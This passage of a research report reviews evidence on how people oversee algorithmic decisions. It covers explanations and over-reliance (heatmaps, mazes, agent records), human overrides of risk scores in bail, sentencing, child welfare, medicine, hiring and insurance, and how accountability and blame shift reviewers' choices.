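| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, although its visibly bad reasons should have made this a favourable test for explanations. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a version of the model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that pointed to low bone density. Any of these clinicians would have known that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia.

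That gain was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. Even with the heatmap, though, clinicians did much worse than they had with no AI.

The heatmap may be part of the problem, because it shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output but not how. The ribs lie across the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician who saw a bright patch could have supplied a sensible medical reason for it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means.

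Other medical evidence is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction. It reached 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain was not significant. The review also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not test whether heatmaps improved their diagnoses.

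*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation will lead people to trust bad advice.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Some researchers blamed these results on a fixed human weakness for whatever a machine suggests. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh effort against benefit. A reviewer can accept the output, which takes no effort, work out the answer alone, or use the explanation to check the output. Checking is worth it when

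chance that the output is wrong × value of catching the error > effort of checking

If an officer thinks one output in five is wrong and would spend ten minutes to avoid a mistake, it is worth spending up to two minutes checking each output. An explanation should therefore change what the officer does if it cuts the check from fifteen minutes to one, but not if it cuts it only to eight, however accurate the explanation is.

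Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, because they could make a maze harder without changing anything else. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. It also highlighted its route for some participants, and the route went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. It also made no difference on 25 by 25 mazes, where the researchers had expected an improvement. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much faster than solving a maze that large alone.

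In the other studies, the route reduced over-reliance more when it was easy to follow than when the AI gave it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid more. These results suggest that over-reliance is at least partly a choice and that an employer can influence it.

It also suggests a possible reason for the earlier failures. Someone deciding whether a beer review is positive has to read it anyway, so highlighting words saves little effort.

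However, a maze is an unusually good subject for explanation, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The nurse's list of factors couldn't show that the refusal was a mistake. It correctly included her eight months in the job but omitted the fact that mattered, her eleven years as a nurse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify whether the answer is correct.

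### Making the reviewer think first

Another approach keeps the same explanation but changes when the reviewer sees it. Doctors use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tried three in their experiment on meals with 199 participants. One made people choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third hid it until they clicked a button.

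The AI was right about three meals in four. For the other meals, people often accepted its choice of ingredient:

| | Accepted the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | Chose correctly over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people succeeded more than three times as often if the design forced them to think. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had never seen an AI's suggestion, and their overall success barely improved. Judging from the averages, their success when the AI was right fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's suggestions in general, including the correct ones.

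This experiment does not prove that reviewers should decide before they see the model's output, though it is sometimes taken as proof. The table combines all three designs, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. The third apartment experiment separately supports the idea, since people there also made their own estimates first.

Participants found the forcing designs more complicated, but on average liked them only slightly less than the ordinary display, and the difference was not significant. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chose its review screen based on staff preference could easily choose the less safe one. The benefits may also be uneven, because on the full task, which included finding a good replacement ingredient, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

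### Explanations from language models

An explanation in fluent prose might be easier to check than a list of weights, or it might only be easier to believe. The results so far differ by task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation made them more confident without making them any more accurate. In another, which used a different task, people who saw explanations were the most likely to agree with right predictions and to recover from wrong ones. An organisation therefore can't assume that a result from one kind of decision will hold for its own.

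Language models also work as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and comparing prices. A reviewer then has to judge a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such a record, using Microsoft's agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew this kind of software.

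In the first study, people worked with the agent and its full record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed.

The second study compared shorter displays. People identified 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the displays covered different tasks, but the participants' comments help explain the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent carried out every step correctly, just as a sensible list of factors is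 weak evidence that the nurse will default.

In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary record with a new display that included the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

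The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, where people judged a correct answer to be wrong. Each display had 48 judgements, half of them about wrong answers, and the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement in catching mistakes, but the results show no sign of one. Participants could also use a web browser and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

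A bank would benefit from the time saved. But an officer who is more confident in a wrong decision is less likely to ask a colleague or phone the applicant, and the bank would not see this in its figures on speed.

### What happens after the first week

Most of these experiments were short. Bansal's participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews, and Buçinca's finished in about 15 minutes. A loan officer may use the same screen for years, and could get better at spotting the model's weak points or stop reading the explanations.

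Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is what assistance does for someone who receives it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had it all along and someone who is new to it. Together they make up the overall effect:

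overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

If a new explanation raised an officer's accuracy by 4 points in the first week, and habit then lowered it by 5, the officer would end up 1 point less accurate than with no assistance. A one-afternoon trial would have measured only the 4-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is how well people decide after the assistance is withdrawn, compared with people who never had it. This would measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about.

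Experience does change how much people use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although a failure at something easy might seem more alarming. But people who use a system less don't necessarily know when to use it, and an officer who has seen several bad refusals could start to override good ones too.

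### What a reviewer needs from an explanation

Explanations have worked best when people could use them to verify the output. The highlighted route through a large maze made this possible, and a list of the agent's assumptions did to some extent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* concludes that written justifications help people spot errors better when they include outside information suited to the subject. In the nurse's case, "four credit applications since the spring" would be more useful if each application were linked to its record, because the officer could then see that three were for the same car.

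The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on questions where the model had low confidence, which are the kind that selective review would send to a person. People who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers and did not show the same sign of over-reliance. A bank could do something similar by having one employee establish the nurse's work history before anyone sees the model's estimate.

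Withholding facts from reviewers makes it harder for them to catch a model's mistakes. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people who estimated house prices on their own tended to make larger errors when the screen hid three of the ten facts about a house. An officer who sees only the five most heavily weighted of two hundred factors is missing far more information.

Finally, checking takes time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that working oversight needs time and resources, as well as detectable errors, a reviewer able to spot them, and an effective way to intervene. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found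 this ineffective and frustrating. At that pace, the loan officer would have time to read the nurse's list of factors but not to phone her.

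## What happens to decisions when people can override an algorithm?

When a model predicts better than the people who review it, their overrides usually make decisions less accurate than following the model would. These people still tend to decide better with the model than without it. A minority of reviewers improve on a good model, apparently because they use relevant facts that the model lacks. These reviewers are hard to identify because they override about as often as their colleagues.

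### Better than people alone, worse than the model alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

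To compare very different tasks, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

What mattered most was who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 over the better one. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team had used the same design and an equally accurate AI on two tasks, and its results show the pattern:

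| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

In these experiments, giving a person the last word reduced accuracy when the model predicted better than the person. This complicates the case for laws that require a reviewer, since banks and agencies often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff. However, few participants could learn something new, for example by phoning an applicant. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular office.

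*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent example of the accuracy lost when people can override an algorithm. Its 373 participants each read ten statements about events such as a car accident and judged whether the writer was lying. They also saw verdicts from a fictitious AI, which the researchers set to be right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others. With the accurate AI, participants' judgements had an AUC (here, the chance of ranking a true statement above a lie) of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI's own verdicts. With the poor AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

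When the AI called a statement a lie, participants moved its rating an average of 19 points towards the truth on a 100-point scale, compared with only 5 points the other way when it called a statement true. They made larger changes when the AI was more confident that a statement was a lie. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their ability to spot lies and partly to the negative social consequences of accusing someone. A loan officer who dislikes turning people down might override in a similar way, which would help the nurse but also applicants who go on to default.

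### Control makes people readier to use a model

Letting people override a model can also make them accept it more readily. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, in an experiment they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from a person, and the researchers truthfully told them that the two were equally accurate.

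In Sele and Chugunova's study, 66 per cent of students chose the model when they had to submit its estimate unchanged. When they could adjust the estimate, the share rose by 7 percentage points, and they also felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust a bad one, they changed it by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed to act as an emergency brake, which is the main purpose of human review under many laws.

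The participants were students who had only a few facts about strangers, so a specialist with the whole file might do better. The experiment still shows that people can welcome the power to override an algorithm, use it, and feel more confident in the result while making it worse.

### Bail judges in one American city

The best evidence from real decisions concerns bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a fuller description of the charges. The judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for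 release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

To make the comparison fair, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would match it exactly, however strict or lenient the judge was.

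Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers followed the trend from stricter judges to these lenient ones to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved if released.

In one study of judges who could override an algorithm, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. But 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, so human review can improve on even a good model's decisions.

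The estimate assumes that the judges were trying only to follow the law by releasing most people while keeping misconduct low. That is a fair assumption in this city, because the law barred other aims and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. However, the setting was less favourable to human judgement than the loan officer's phone call. Judges generally decided before the hearing, based on the report, and the hearing itself lasted less than five minutes and usually included no questions to the defendant.

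The judges did respond to the recommendations, as the share of people released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment to separate the effect of the advice from that of the score, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. So a judge can override the algorithm often and still depend on it in close cases.

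### When a judge wants something else

People may override an algorithm because they are weighing something other than what it predicts. In sentencing, for example, judges may legitimately consider punishment and blame as well as risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing. The legislature wanted judges to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges did give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

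Much of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their age raised their scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully agree with the prediction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports simulations suggesting that strictly following the recommendations would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Whether the overrides were mistakes therefore depends partly on how much weight the state gives to reducing imprisonment and to preventing reoffending.

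Respect for youth does not explain why the judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied. Green cites similar evidence from bail, where judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Discretion led to unequal treatment in these courts, although lawmakers often describe it as a protection against biased scores.

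### Two randomised trials

Researchers have also run two trials of a bail score, the Public Safety Assessment, in which they randomly chose which cases came with the score. The assessment rates defendants on nine factors covering age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties.

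In the cases without the score, the researchers still calculated what it would have recommended. This shows how often judge and algorithm would have agreed anyway:

| | Wisconsin, without score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
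| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with it by about 6 percentage points in both places. In Wisconsin, judges who saw the score agreed with it three-quarters of the time, but most of that agreement would have happened without it. Override rates are therefore poor evidence of an algorithm's influence unless we know what the reviewer would have decided alone.

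Wisconsin judges were also more lenient than the algorithm advised, while Utah judges were much harsher. Even when they saw the score, Utah judges demanded cash bail from about 72 per cent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing without it. They worked from paper files, with no hearing.

In Wisconsin, the score did not significantly change how often judges made errors. An error meant releasing someone who then misbehaved, or requiring cash bail from someone who would not have misbehaved. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the same trial, also found little overall effect, with some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. If the judges had always followed the recommendations, they would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than they did.

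That last result does not necessarily contradict the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and asked whether the algorithm or the judges ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the recommendations as they stood, which were for cash bail in more than a third of cases, although only 5 per cent of the defendants were later arrested for a new violent offence. A rule that strict will produce many false alarms even if it ranks people well. The Wisconsin judges may have been correcting for a badly placed cut-off, which the county could have moved instead.

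Imai and colleagues do not conclude whether judges in Utah made better decisions with the score. The answer depends on how much harm cash bail does, how bad a new crime is, and how serious a mistake it is to demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The more harmful cash bail is, the better the decisions with the score look, because the score made judges more lenient.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that, across the field, risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a simulation in which a machine-learning model, deciding alone, could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Courts have seen little of this improvement where judges keep the final say, although the scores they use are also much simpler than the simulated model.

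### Hospitals

Doctors lose some of the benefit of a good model in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues found that unless radiologists can correct these habits, assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone is usually better than having a radiologist use the AI.

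Other radiologists made the opposite mistake and relied on AI too much. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of both beginners and experienced radiologists fell significantly. Under-reliance and over-reliance can exist in the same profession, so telling doctors in general to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

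Doctors also depart from written guidelines, which resemble an algorithm's advice, and these departures can reflect either expertise or a lack of it. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat in which most departures had no measurable medical justification. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

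### Hiring and lending

Human review might be worth having even if it made decisions less accurate, provided it stopped discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI that discriminated and others with advice from one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

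The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but were still affected by the professionals' own biases. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

This is closer to the loan officer's situation than most of the evidence, and it suggests a limit on what reviewing individual cases can do. A reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing that a model refuses women slightly more often than similar men. Somebody has to compare the outcomes of many applications, and an auditor with the bank's records can do that without reviewing any decision before it takes effect.

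### Child-welfare screeners who rejected faulty scores

The strongest case for human review comes from Allegheny County, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20 to help hotline staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed the algorithm some wrong inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. This created a natural test of whether they could recognize the wrong scores.

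*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's scores after the county introduced it, so they had not started ignoring it in general.

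The screeners had a good chance of catching this error because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. They could often see the facts that the faulty system had misread. The study is strong evidence that experienced staff can notice a malfunction, but weaker evidence about whether they can improve on the algorithm when it works as intended.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied fairness in the same agency for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), analysing four years of decisions and interviewing staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 per cent, but the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Staff said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's mistakes. This result differs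 from the one in Virginia's courts, where discretion seems to have added a racial disparity. However, the comparison is with a policy the county never used, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that screeners chose the right children to investigate. The effect on accuracy was less clear.

### Review that takes a second

Judges override risk scores freely, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut. But judges are unusually independent, and staff with a supervisor, a target and a long queue can behave very differently.

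Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A computer placed each person in one of three categories, based on interview answers and background data, and the category determined what help they could get. People in the third category, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little. A counsellor could change the category, but Polish researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that counsellors did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abolished the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

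The time reviewers spend on each case is better evidence of whether they examine it than the override rate, which would also be low if the system were very accurate. In 2023 ProPublica reported on the American health insurer Cigna, whose computer system checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

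Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures, that it used simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, but the patient may still get the bill. Whether or not the software counts as AI, no doctor can judge in 1.2 seconds whether a test was medically necessary.

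Police officers can defer to an algorithm even when they check its output. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He also describes how Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

The EDPS adds that operators may feel unqualified to challenge a system or fear the consequences of overriding it if it turns out to have been right. Fear of blame can affect judges too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

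### What good overrides depend on

The phone call to the nurse worked because it produced facts that the bank's model did not have. The bail data suggest that such facts separate good reviewers from bad ones, but can also do harm. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict each group of judges' decisions using only the information that the original algorithm used. The skilled judges did better than the model's predictions of their decisions, so their extra information was helping. The less skilled judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, so they would have decided better by ignoring everything the algorithm couldn't see.

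Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave, and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant posed a threat. In a survey, they put much more importance on demographic factors such as race than skilled judges did. Skilled judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, although the two groups had a similar number of years of experience.

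Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an experiment in which members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial algorithm, and they attribute this largely to the immediate feedback participants received. People in studies without feedback did considerably worse. Real reviewers get little feedback, and a loan officer gets none on the refusals they let stand.

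After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled bail judges became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change. A regular tally of how all their overrides had turned out would have given the judges a better idea of the risk than a single vivid case did.

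Workload limits how much of this a reviewer can use. Polish counsellors had the person in front of them and Cigna's doctors had access to medical files, but information and feedback don't help a reviewer who has no time to look at them. Extra time costs money and may achieve little if the reviewer spends it on the wrong facts.

Since reviewers differ so much, Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule on overrides will suit them all. An organisation could give its best reviewers wide discretion and hold the others closer to the model, but it would first have to identify the best ones. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers' estimates were generally too imprecise to be a reliable measure of any individual judge's performance.

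## Does holding the reviewer responsible improve decisions?

People usually take more care over a decision if they know beforehand that they will have to explain it to someone who wants to hear how they made it. Blaming them for bad results is less useful. If 600 cases are too few to tell a good bail judge from a bad one, a single default is almost no evidence about a loan officer. But the bank's credit committee sees the defaults and not the refused applicants who would have repaid. An officer who knows this has a reason to avoid approving loans that might default, even if that means refusing more people who would have repaid.

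### What people do when they expect to explain themselves

Automation bias can be large enough that a little more care would help a great deal. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automatic monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always right and the monitor was not. They still did better overall than the students without a monitor.

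In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. A bank that instead holds its officers accountable for how many files they clear can't count on the same benefit.

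Accountability helped professionals less. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable and to check carefully. Pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so the experiment may have added little accountability. Extra accountability could also add little for loan officers.

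Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and found that the effect of accountability depends heavily on the conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know and that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what answer the audience wants tend to give it. People who have already committed to a decision when they learn they must explain it mostly look for reasons why they were right.

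Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish answering for how one decided (process accountability) from answering for how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Process accountability tends to make people weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability can make them persist with a failing course of action to justify having chosen it. Outcome accountability is also unfair to careful loan officers. Suppose an officer grants 50 loans to applicants who each have a true default risk of 10 per cent. All 50 decisions are right under the bank's 15 per cent cut-off, but about five borrowers will still default.

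More effort can also make a judgement worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people tried to use all the information they had, including irrelevant details. The weaker bail judges already gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and telling them to take more care might only have made them study it longer. A later review, Hall (2015), cites research linking accountability to more age stereotyping. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, accountability sometimes led managers to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

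### How blame shifts the point at which people override

Suppose a loan officer wants only to avoid blame and thinks there is a probability *q* that the model is wrong about an applicant. Let *f* be the blame for following a wrong output and *o* the blame for an override that turns out to be wrong. The officer overrides only if

q × f > (1 − q) × o

or, rearranged, if *q* is greater than o/(o + f). When both mistakes bring equal blame, the officer overrides whenever the model is more likely wrong than right. If a failed override brings three times as much blame, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and an officer who is 70 per cent sure that a refusal is wrong will let it stand. If following the model is a complete defence, *f* is zero and the officer never overrides.

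In lending, *f* tends towards zero even without a rule that sets it there, because wrongful refusals go undetected. The loan officer in the nurse's case took a personal risk by granting the loan and would have taken almost none by refusing it.

Judges seem to respond to this kind of exposure. Albright measured an increase in lenient bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone with low or moderate predicted risk. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50 per cent although the predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform judges. Some of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions and were told to consider them under the new policy, but Albright attributes most of it to the recommendation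 itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges could see without a score that these people were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad result with whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright did not measure blame, and some judges may have read the recommendation as state policy. If the explanation is right, the effect was not necessarily harmful. A judge who releases someone takes the blame for a later crime, while the harm of needless detention seldom reaches the news. The recommendation may have partly corrected that imbalance. But judges could also share the blame for following a mistaken recommendation.

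Tennis shows what people do when a machine can expose their errors, and researchers know which calls were right. From 2006 players could challenge an official's call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, show the stadium where the ball had landed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 matches before this change and 589 after it. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the share that officials wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent, once players could challenge. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

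When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is usually settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, in front of players who may object. Officials moved towards wrong "in" calls, which were less awkward to correct. After Hawk-Eye exposed a mistake, they also shifted their later close calls in that match away from the same kind of mistake, and the shift was stronger after a wrong "out" call.

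Knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes did not make the officials careless. Their overall error rate within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evidence that they shifted from one type of error to the other is fairly good, though it becomes statistically uncertain when Almog and colleagues compare only tournaments observed both with and without challenges. Here a machine reviews a person, the reverse of the three-part scheme, but an officer whose overrides are audited is in a similar position to the officials. If the bank audits only the loans that officers grant against the model's advice, it should expect more wrongful refusals, which the audit will not find.

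### Doctors who disagree with an AI

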